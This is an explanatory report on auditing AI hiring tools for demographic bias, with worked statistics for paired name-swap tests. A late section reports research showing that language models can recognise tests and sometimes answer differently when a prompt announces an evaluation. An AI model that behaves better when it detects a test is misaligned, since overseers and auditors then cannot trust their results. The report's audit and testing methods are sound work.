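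An employer sees only its own decisions. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they judge independently, someone who applies to all three has a 6.4% chance of three rejections (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all use the same model and cut-off, the chance is 40%, because all three make the same decision about each applicant. Each employer's selection rates and impact ratios would be the same in both cases, so no employer could distinguish them through an internal audit.

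Bommasani and colleagues use "systemic rejection" to mean that an applicant is not recommended for any position they apply to. They could measure this because pymetrics gave each applicant one identity number across all employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, four independent decisions would produce about 3%. Using the actual rejection rate of each position, Bommasani and colleagues also found more systemic rejection than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected from all ten. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

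Part of the overlap came from reusing game results and models. Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and used them again for later applications, so one poor performance could count against someone repeatedly. Forty-two models were also used for positions at more than one company, but few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. Most of the overlap came from different models that weighed the same results in similar ways.

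For comparison, the team reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce. The team takes this as a sign that relying on one vendor causes the excess. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the earlier researchers designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers that share no software would still reject many of the same weak ones. Without an independent measure of applicant quality, nobody can say how much of the excess comes from the vendor.

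Applying to more positions lowers an applicant's risk of being rejected by all of them, but slowly. When pymetrics reran its sample of applicants through 495 models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their earlier choices through shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

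Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that employers' use of the same algorithm need not leave more people out of work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whatever software the employers use. If two firms use the same ranking, the second can still hire the best candidate left after the first has hired. If two firms each hire one of three candidates using random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one to check.

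Their argument is sound for a fixed number of jobs, and it usefully corrects the idea that shared software must raise unemployment. But they accept that the choice of system changes who goes without a job. They mention Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that the employers all used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly picked up on his mental health condition. An audit at any one of them would have recorded a single rejection. Only the vendor, or a regulator or researcher with the vendor's data, could have seen the pattern.

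### Missing data and groups that the records leave out

Disparities are harder to detect when some applicants don't state their group, even if those applicants are no different from the rest. About 60% of pymetrics's applicants gave no race. Suppose only 40% of the insurer's applicants for the claims job state their group, and that they are typical of everyone. The auditor sees 80 people from each group, of whom 48 advanced in one and 36 in the other. The rates are still 60% and 45%, but z falls from 3.0 to 1.9, so the disparity is no longer statistically significant.

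For pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues expect that missing data made them underestimate the total adverse impact. They could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race, and they did not test positions where fewer than 30 people had stated it. Their count of positions with adverse impact is therefore probably too low. The percentage could be off in either direction, because employers that let the vendor ask about race may differ from those that didn't.

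In other data, the people who state their race may differ from those who don't. If applicants who expect discrimination are less willing to state their race, and employers do treat them worse, the tool will look fairer in the records than it is. An auditor can at least compare the selection rates of people who did and didn't answer. If the rates are far apart, the impact ratio for those who answered is a poor estimate for everyone else.

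An employer gains little legal protection by not collecting the data needed to calculate disparities. Under the EEOC guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact from missing records if the employer also has fewer members of a group in a job than the labour market would suggest. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the reports in which employers give the demographics of their staff (EEOC, 2026). Those reports cover employees, so they do not provide selection rates for applicants.

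Combinations of traits need a separate calculation. If a tool screens 100 applicants from each of four groups and advances 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women, then women and men advance at the same rate, and so do Black and white applicants. Both standard comparisons give a ratio of 1, even though Black women advance at only two-thirds the rate of white women.

Pymetrics's figures for sex alone show adverse impact against women in only 17 positions, or 1.75% of those tested, and those positions received 0.6% of women's applications. But 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Some of this increase comes from the method. Splitting applicants by both race and sex creates more and smaller groups, and the highest selection rate among them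 tends to be higher, partly by chance. That lowers the ratio for every other group, including white women. Bommasani and colleagues interpret the combined results as showing broadly the same racial disparities for men and women.

Disability is much harder to audit in this way. The guidelines call for employers to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, and do not cover the laws on age or disability discrimination. An employer can often estimate age from the dates on a CV, but few applicants disclose a disability before they are hired. If 1,000 people apply across five jobs and 5% disclose a disability, each job has about ten such applicants, whose disabilities may have little in common. A timed game could put someone with a hand tremor at a disadvantage and make no difference to someone who is deaf, and a single "disabled" category would average the two effects. For most employers, evidence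 about disability has to come from controlled tests instead.

### What a disparity can and cannot prove

A low impact ratio and a high z show that a gap exists and is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show what caused it. An employer that knows its applicants' qualifications can repeat the calculation among those who meet the requirements. With the strict tool, the warehouse hiring forklift drivers would find equal rates among licence holders. This helps only if the qualification is fair. If managers have given group Y lower ratings for the same work, comparing people with equal ratings will hide that bias.

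According to the guidelines, recruiting can also change the ratio. If a company runs a campaign that brings in many more women than usual, including many with less experience, the women's selection rate may fall even though the tool assesses them the same way as before. The auditor should check for such campaigns before attributing a disparity to the tool.

US law similarly separates a disparity from a violation. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises US government agencies on the law, describes three steps in a claim under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The person complaining must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds,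 the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. Selection rates bear mainly on the first step. On the third, Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics could have built models that served employers as well with less adverse impact.

The same opinion, dated June 9, 2026, calls the guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent. It would let employers defend almost any practice that rationally serves a business purpose. In July, the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the agency planned to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescinding them would not change the arithmetic or Title VII, under which applicants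 can still sue over disparate impact. State regulators can act too. The article advises employers to continue collecting and keeping the data.

An employer that finds a disparity cannot simply advance more people from the group selected less often. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out promotion exam results because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results was unlawful discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable. The insurer with a ratio of 0.75 would take less legal risk by finding out which part of its screening causes the gap and whether the job requires that part.

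## Testing with matched applications that differ in one detail

The insurer's records show that its tool advances 60% of applicants from group X and 45% from group Y for the claims job. The tool may be responding to group membership or to something else in the applications. A paired test can separate these explanations, because the applications in each pair differ only in one signal of group membership, usually the name. If the outputs differ consistently over enough pairs, that signal must have caused the difference.

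### From job advertisements to language models

Social scientists developed the method to study discrimination by people. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, each with a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that a better résumé helped applicants with white names substantially but brought no comparable gain to those with Black names. The later experiment that Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

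An auditor can submit the same résumé to an LLM under two different names, because the model normally retains nothing from one separate query to the next. Each résumé then serves as its own control, and testing a thousand pairs costs little more than the computing time. Field researchers who study human employers instead send comparable résumés with randomly assigned names, since an employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would become suspicious.

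### Designing the test

The best CVs for an internal audit are those of the employer's own applicants for the job in question. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups. Besides changing the name, they had to match pronouns and titles to the new identity, replace the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, and remove details such as a mention of a husband.

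Invented CVs take less work but may lack the variety of real ones. For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had LLMs write ten CVs for each of 70 professions, and acknowledges that they were closely matched in quality. That makes a preference easier to detect. A tool will probably advance an outstanding candidate and reject a hopeless one under any name, so borderline CVs produce most of the differences. But to estimate how many real applicants a bias affects, the auditor needs the same mix of strong and weak CVs that the employer receives.

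The names have to signal the group clearly. Gaebler and colleagues took 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter records, trained a model to predict race and sex from them, and kept the 20 most predictable full names for each of their eight groups. Hoffstedde and colleagues chose Japanese first names by their final sound and character, which together indicate sex very reliably. Gaebler and colleagues also asked the LLMs to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, an auditor who finds no difference can't tell whether the model identified the group but didn't treat it differently, or failed to identify it.

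Names also carry other information, such as social class, so a test should use many names per group. Even then, signaling group membership in another way might give a different result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different signals for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the choice of signal could alter both the size and direction of the apparent bias.

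The auditor also chooses whether the model returns yes-or-no answers or scores. Yes-or-no answers convert directly into selection rates, but scores pick up smaller effects. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), models that gave scores gave the required qualifications unequal weight in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model. With yes-or-no decisions, that number fell to 15. If the employer's tool produces scores, the auditor should analyse both the scores and the decisions that follow from the employer's usual cut-off.

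The test should present candidates as the tool does, either one at a time or in a comparison. Comparisons need an extra precaution because many LLMs tend to choose the candidate in a particular position. The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favored position in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. An auditor who always listed the woman first would mistake this position bias for sex bias. Rozado avoided the problem by presenting each pair of CVs twice and swapping the names the second time.

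A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters an LLM's choice of words. Gao and colleagues set it to zero because the model then nearly always gives the same answer to the same query. An employer whose tool runs at a higher temperature should test it at that temperature and repeat each query. Repeating queries gives a more precise result for the CVs in the test, but it does not replace testing more CVs.

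### From paired outcomes to a margin of error

Suppose the insurer submits each of the 400 applications for the claims job twice, once with a name typical of group X and once with a name typical of group Y.

| | Advanced with a group Y name | Rejected with a group Y name |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced with a group X name | 180 | 40 |
| Rejected with a group X name | 20 | 160 |

With group X names, the tool advances 180 + 40 = 220 of the 400 applications, or 55%. With group Y names, it advances 180 + 20 = 200, or 50%. The gap comes entirely from the 60 applications for which the name changed the decision. Let b be the number that advanced only with a group X name, c the number that advanced only with a group Y name, and n the number of pairs:

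difference = (b − c) ÷ n = (40 − 20) ÷ 400 = 0.05

margin of error = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = 1.96 × √59 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.038

The name therefore changes the interview rate by 5 percentage points, give or take 3.8. The range from 1.2 to 8.8 excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A z-test for two separate groups would miss the effect, giving a z of 1.4, because it doesn't account for both sets containing the same CVs.

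Gao and colleagues tested 14 models this way, using invented candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, advanced only the candidate with the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The formulas give a gap of 2.12 percentage points, with a margin of 0.30. The model made the same decision about both candidates in 94% of pairs, so a small test could easily have missed the bias. With 100 pairs, the margin would have been about 4.7 points. An auditor would need roughly 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size.

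These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a posting or CV may not be. Gao and colleagues used each posting for four pairs, so they also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings, and their conclusions did not change. This dependence can be a bigger problem in a small audit. For example, 40 CVs with 25 pairs of names each make 1,000 pairs, but if names affect the tool's output mainly for one kind of CV, the result depends on how many of the 40 are of that kind.

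### What the test adds to decision records

In the insurer's records, the gap between the groups was 15 points. Because the paired test used the same 400 applications, the insurer can divide that gap into two parts. Suppose the tool advanced 120 of group X's 200 applications with group X names and 110 with group Y names. Of group Y's 200 applications, it advanced 100 with group X names and 90 with group Y names. Changing the name moves each group's rate by 5 points, and group X is still 10 points ahead when both groups have the same kind of name.

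The decision records alone could not have supported this division. Gaebler and colleagues faced the same difficulty when GPT-3.5 rated the real teaching applicants from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often if a 4 was enough. The figures were imprecise, and nobody could tell whether the differences came from the model or the applicants. The paired test showed that the model did respond to the signals of race and sex.

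The insurer's other 10 points must come from the rest of the application. Group X may have more experience with claims, or the tool may reward a proxy for group membership, such as a particular college. A test that changes only names holds all of this constant, so it can't show whether the reason is fair. If the insurer stopped the tool from responding to names, the impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to about 0.82, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule even though most of the gap would remain.

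A tool that never receives names will show no difference in a name test but may still produce large disparities. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications and had nine LLMs score them. For eight of the nine, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group was below 0.8. The researchers work for Eightfold, a vendor whose own product did better in the comparison, and the ratios don't show how much of the difference came from qualifications.

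Names also reveal little about disability and give only a rough idea of age. To test for disability bias, an auditor can add a line about volunteering for a disability organisation to one application and a line about similar work for another charity to the other. Age is harder to test because moving a graduation date back by 20 years leaves 20 years to fill with either extra experience or a gap, and either could cause a difference in the result.

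### Which groups LLMs favour

Most tests of chat models find a preference for women over men with the same qualifications. Gaebler and colleagues found that the eight models they tested generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers supplied only the CV, and when they changed the location to a mostly white school district in West Virginia.

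In an experiment by An, Huang and colleagues, five models scored about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100, with qualifications assigned at random (*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, 2024; *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). All five favoured women, but most gave Black men lower scores than white men. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

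These small differences can affect who passes, because many candidates score close to a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of candidates would pass. The bias would raise Black women's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. A test of race alone would barely detect this bias, because the advantage for Black women offsets most of the penalty for Black men. With equal numbers of men and women, the average scores of Black and white candidates would differ by only 0.07 points.

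Rozado asked 22 models to choose between a man's and a woman's CV for jobs in 70 professions. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model had a statistically significant preference for women, and women were chosen more often in every profession, although the result for carpenters could have been due to chance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected 22 gender biases across six models and three decision tasks. All of them favoured women, but the hiring task covered only software engineering.

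Results from other tests differ. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open models 332,044 real job ads from an Indian government portal. For each ad, the model had to recommend either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", whom the prompt described as equally qualified. The share of recommendations for Ms. X ranged from 1.4% to 87.3%. The researchers then reversed the order of the two titles in the prompt, and the last column of the table averages the results from both orders.

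| Model | Woman chosen, original order | Woman chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

Ministral appeared to be the most biased against women, but its result was almost entirely an effect of the order. According to the paper's abstract, most of the models tend to favour men, but only Qwen and Llama-3.1 do when the results are averaged over the two orders. Those two models gave nearly the same result in both orders, so their preference for men is real, at least in this task.

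Some tests find no overall preference. *Can AI Judge You?* added Indian names to CVs, with 80 versions of each CV, and found no general effect on scores, although scores did differ for some combinations of model and job. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared applications that differed only by name in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Its yes-or-no hiring test was large enough to detect a gap of about half a percentage point, so a lack of data is not a convincing explanation for the absence of a significant difference there.

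### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that newer models have different biases. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white and male names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. Wang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models and found that post-training increased the advantage for women and Black candidates, which supports this idea.

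But one model is weak evidence about all models released in 2023. Gaebler and colleagues also tested models from that year, including Claude 2, and found no general preference for men or white applicants. Results conflict even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured white men in Gao and colleagues' test, women and racial minorities in Gaebler and colleagues' test, and women but not Black men in An and colleagues' test. The researchers used different tasks and may have used different versions of the model, so the model's age can't be the whole explanation.

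The type of model may also matter. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. These models favoured white names in 85% of comparisons. They favoured men's names in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Embedding models don't go through the same post-training as chat assistants, so this result fits the idea that post-training produces the preference for women. However, ranking CVs by similarity is also a different task from judging a candidate, so post-training may not explain the difference.

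The effect of scoring versus comparing is clearer, because Rozado tried both with the same CVs and models. When the models scored each CV separately, women's average advantage was negligible (0.09 standard deviations), and no individual model showed a significant difference. A slight preference may not move a score from 7 to 8, but it can decide a choice between two nearly equal candidates. This explains why some tests find larger biases than others, but not why some models favour men.

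Whether a model favors men or women may depend on the job. The models Rozado tested chose women more often in professions where more women work (a correlation of 0.48). In the Indian data, Llama-3.1 recommended the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Its choices also varied with the wording of the advertisements, but wording varies with occupation in real advertisements, so these figures can't separate the two effects.

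Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote their own advertisements to test wording directly. The prompt stated a candidate's sex or race, and six small open models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to that candidate. When the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. With words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. The job titles also differed, but the change in women's scores remained when the models saw only the descriptions and disappeared when they saw only the titles.

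This is good evidence that wording affects women's scores, but weaker evidence that it reverses the models' preference, because the researchers did not test whether the small gap between women and men under the competitive wording was significant. For race, the average preference did not reverse. When advertisements stressed equal opportunity, white candidates averaged 7.16 and the other groups between 8.26 and 8.45. When advertisements stressed "cultural fit", everyone's scores fell, and those of non-white candidates fell most. Non-white candidates still averaged slightly more than white ones (6.25 to 6.69, against 6.16), and only Mistral clearly penalised them.

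In the tests where models favoured men, the models may also have had too little other information about the candidate. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi supplied no CV, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi told the models only that the candidate was exploring new opportunities. When sex is the only information about a candidate, a model may rely on stereotypes about the job. This explanation is plausible, but both studies also used small models, and neither varied the amount of information. *JobFair* (2024), which used real CVs from three industries, provides some evidence against it. Seven of its ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and Hoffstedde and colleagues report that changing the content of the CVs made little difference to the bias.

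### What a test of one model on one task supports

If the insurer's test shows a gap of 5 points with a margin of 3.8, the insurer can conclude that names affect this tool's decisions about claims handlers. This conclusion applies only to the job, model version, prompt and kinds of names tested. The same model might favour the other group for the sales job, and even small changes to the prompt can alter the result.

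A finding of no difference rules out only gaps larger than its margin of error. If the insurer had found a gap of zero with a margin of 3.8 points, it could have ruled out a large effect but not the 2-point bias that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Opposite effects can also cancel in the average, so an auditor needs enough pairs to check each job and each combination of race and sex separately.

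Published results can help an employer decide what to test, but the employer still has to run the test. For example, adjusting a tool to favour men slightly because of Rozado's study would be a mistake if the tool ran on the version of Qwen that recommended the woman for only 18% of the Indian jobs.

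## Why a clean test result may not hold in use

Even if the insurer's paired test had found no difference between the two kinds of name, the tool could still treat the groups differently in daily use. An LLM's answers depend on everything in the prompt, and test prompts are rarely identical to those the tool receives at work. The auditor's wording may have brought out less bias, or the model may have detected the test and answered more carefully.

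### Wording that brings out less bias

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) examined whether models answer differently when a prompt looks like a test of gender bias. They wrote prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and in whether they gave an explicit instruction or just a sentence to complete. In one item, the least test-like version was "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is". The most test-like version asked which "gendered pronoun" came to mind and ended with "The pronoun is:".

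To compare two versions, Gao and Kreiss added up the changes in the three probabilities, ignoring their signs, and halved the total. If "he", "she" and "they" went from 60%, 30% and 10% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the score would be (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.3. For most of the six open models, the average score was about 0.5, so switching versions moved roughly half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. The more test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

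Part of this effect is unsurprising, since asking for a gendered pronoun is different from asking for the first word that comes to mind. But Gao and Kreiss also reworded two published bias tests to make gender more prominent, and the measured bias changed significantly, sometimes reversing direction. They did not study hiring decisions, but their results are a reason to be cautious about tests that state a candidate's sex outright, as those by Wang and colleagues and by Kitahara and Yamaguchi did, when the employer's tool would normally see only a name.

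A test result can also depend on whether the questions use favourable or unfavourable terms. "Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express much the same stereotype, but a model may reject one and accept the other. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight open models for this effect, partly with BBQ, a standard set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. An item might describe two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and ask which would do the job badly. The favourable version would ask which would do it well. The possible answers are the two applicants and "Unknown", which is correct because the text gives no evidence either way.

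Measured bias was about twice as large on average with unfavourable questions as with favourable ones, and up to four times as large in some categories. On disability, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9 with favourable questions and 13.1 with unfavourable ones, where 0 is ideal and positive scores mean the answers follow the stereotype. An auditor who used only the favourable questions would have found almost no bias in that case. The gap was generally smaller in larger models, and most of the models in the study were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

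An auditor who always chooses the harsher wording can still miss harmful answers. In another test, which invited models to endorse stereotypes, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 8.8% of favourably worded prompts and 3.5% of unfavourably worded ones. Lim and colleagues suggest that models are worse at recognising a harmful stereotype when it sounds positive.

They also tested yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to what a screening tool does. For each question they wrote a version in which "no" was the favourable answer, as when an employer asks "Should we reject this applicant?" instead of "Should we interview this applicant?" The results for Qwen2.5-7B imply that if a man had a 50% chance of a favourable decision, an otherwise identical woman would have a 52% chance with the positive wording and a 33% chance with the negative one. With the negative wording, Gemma-3-12B switched from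 favouring non-binary people over men to favouring men.

Lim and colleagues reduced these differences by having the model restate each question in the opposite terms, write guidelines for a consistent answer and revise its first response. The method shrank the gap between wordings on BBQ by 92% on average, but it took four queries per question.

### How well models recognise a test

Developers have long worried that models behave better when they detect a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can detect one. They showed the models records from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the person making the request seemed to need the result. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

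The models' accuracy at telling tests from real interactions, measured as AUROC, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The most recent models in the study came out in March 2026, so current ones are probably better.

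A single phrase can lead a model to treat a request as a test. One record contained a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the request as ordinary business. If an auditor adds a line about "evaluation" to a screening prompt, the model could likewise treat the prompt as a test.

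These figures are an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because Li and colleagues asked about testing directly. Models also often mistake real use for a test. In a separate experiment in the same study, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers labelled the sessions as tests. The study's collection included 21 records from two bias tests, but Li and colleagues did not report separate results for them, so the study does not show how easily a model would recognise a test made of CVs.

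### Whether recognising a test changes the answers

The clearest evidence of an effect comes from an experiment in *Value Leakage* that did not involve hiring or bias against any group of people. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet under which the user and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Half of the prompts reversed this rule. The bias was the model's tendency to shift its estimate towards the side that helped the good cause, although the user had asked for the most accurate number.

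The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt didn't mention a bet, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. If p is the share of estimates on the good side, then:

bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

A model that landed on the good side 90% of the time would have a bias of 0.8, which is about what Betley and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16.

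The researchers then repeated the experiment with some of the models, adding an opening sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias fell in almost every model. It nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This shows that the same model can look biased or unbiased on the same question depending on whether the prompt announces a test. But few auditors would announce one, and the sentence announcing it may have worked only as a reminder to be careful. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged and altering the internal activations associated with recognising a test. This changed how the models responded to requests that raised safety concerns, though the effect differed between models.

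Other evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning, which sometimes includes a remark such as "this appears to be a test". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that several studies have linked such spontaneous remarks to more refusals and higher safety scores. The prompts could explain this link, since an obviously dangerous request is likely to produce both a refusal and a remark about being tested.

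When researchers inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of eight open models, or deleted them, the models' answers mostly stayed the same. Kaplan (2026) cites this finding in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan also deliberately trained two small models on harmful advice and found that their behaviour changed at least as much on the most test-like questions as on the others. If the models had been hiding the change from tests, it should have been smaller on those questions.

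However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activations of six open models differed between test prompts and real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that it had recognised a test, and the activations barely predicted which responses would give one. A model may therefore still recognise the test after a remark about it is deleted, and an auditor who finds no such remarks can't conclude that the model mistook the test for real work.

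Models can recognise many tests, but the evidence that this changes their behaviour is mixed, and none of these experiments measured its effect on bias in hiring. Even without knowing that effect, an employer can reduce the risk by making the test hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

### Making the test resemble daily use

The insurer should take its test cases from the tool's own logs. Real applications contain typing errors, odd layouts and irrelevant details that invented CVs tend to lack, so they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. To check whether changing the names has made the applications look artificial, the auditor can mix 100 altered applications with 100 untouched ones and ask the model, in separate queries, whether each comes from a test. If the model does no better than chance, it probably didn't produce a clean result by recognising the test. Li and colleagues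 reason that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously, although they note that this assumes the model answers honestly. Old logs can't show how the tool will treat applicants unlike those who applied before.

The test should use the full production prompt, including the standing instructions, the job description and whatever the tool adds about the company, with the same model settings. Otherwise, the tested model may behave very differently from the employer's tool. When Betley and colleagues added the instructions from Anthropic's own chat product, the donation bias of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell by more than half, so a test without those instructions would have overstated the bias in that product. In hiring, a test with a bare prompt can understate the bias, because adding company details can bring back a bias that the bare prompt doesn't show. The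 model's written reasoning may not reveal that bias.

If the vendor keeps its prompt secret, the employer can submit the altered applications through the product and send the results only to the auditor. That makes the test realistic, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt causes a disparity. The result also applies only to the prompt used that day.

Varying the wording addresses that last limitation. Even with fixed standing instructions, job descriptions differ, and recruiters may type their own questions. The auditor can collect the wordings people use and add reversed versions, such as asking whom to reject instead of whom to interview. If the gap between names is 1 percentage point when the insurer asks whom to interview and 6 points when it asks whom to reject, the average of 3.5 describes neither use, so the report should give both figures. Gao and Kreiss likewise recommend reporting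 how far results vary with the prompt. No set of variations covers everything a recruiter might type, and each extra wording adds a chance of a false alarm, so the auditor also needs to correct for multiple tests.

An employer may not know that its model has changed. Kaplan warns that providers update models without changing their names, and describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. The insurer should therefore repeat the test after every change it knows about, and regularly run a smaller version to catch unannounced changes. A change between tests can still affect applicants before anyone notices.

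The auditor also has to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan's method is to test the same model twice and compare the results, which should show no real difference. If the insurer's gap moves by 2 points between those two runs, a 2-point change after an update is weak evidence that the update had an effect.

Employers should also retest for bias when they change how much the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved normally in tests of self-interest and obedience to oversight even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan didn't test demographic bias, but employers often reduce reasoning to save money, and a bias test run with reasoning on may not show how the model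 behaves with less of it.

Finally, the insurer can check the test setup by running the original 400 applications through it with the names unchanged. If the setup is realistic, the results should closely match what the tool decided in live use.

| | Advanced in live use | Advanced in the test setup | Rejected live, advanced in test | Advanced live, rejected in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X (200 applications) | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 8 | 8 |
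| Group Y (200 applications) | 90 (45%) | 110 (55%) | 26 | 6 |

In this example, the gap between the groups is 15 points in live use but 5 in the test setup. The formula for paired outcomes gives a margin of error of 3.9 points for the change in group X's rate and 5.4 for group Y's. The margin for the change in the gap is √(3.9² + 5.4²), or about 6.6 points. The 10-point change is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the insurer should not rely on a name test run in this setup.

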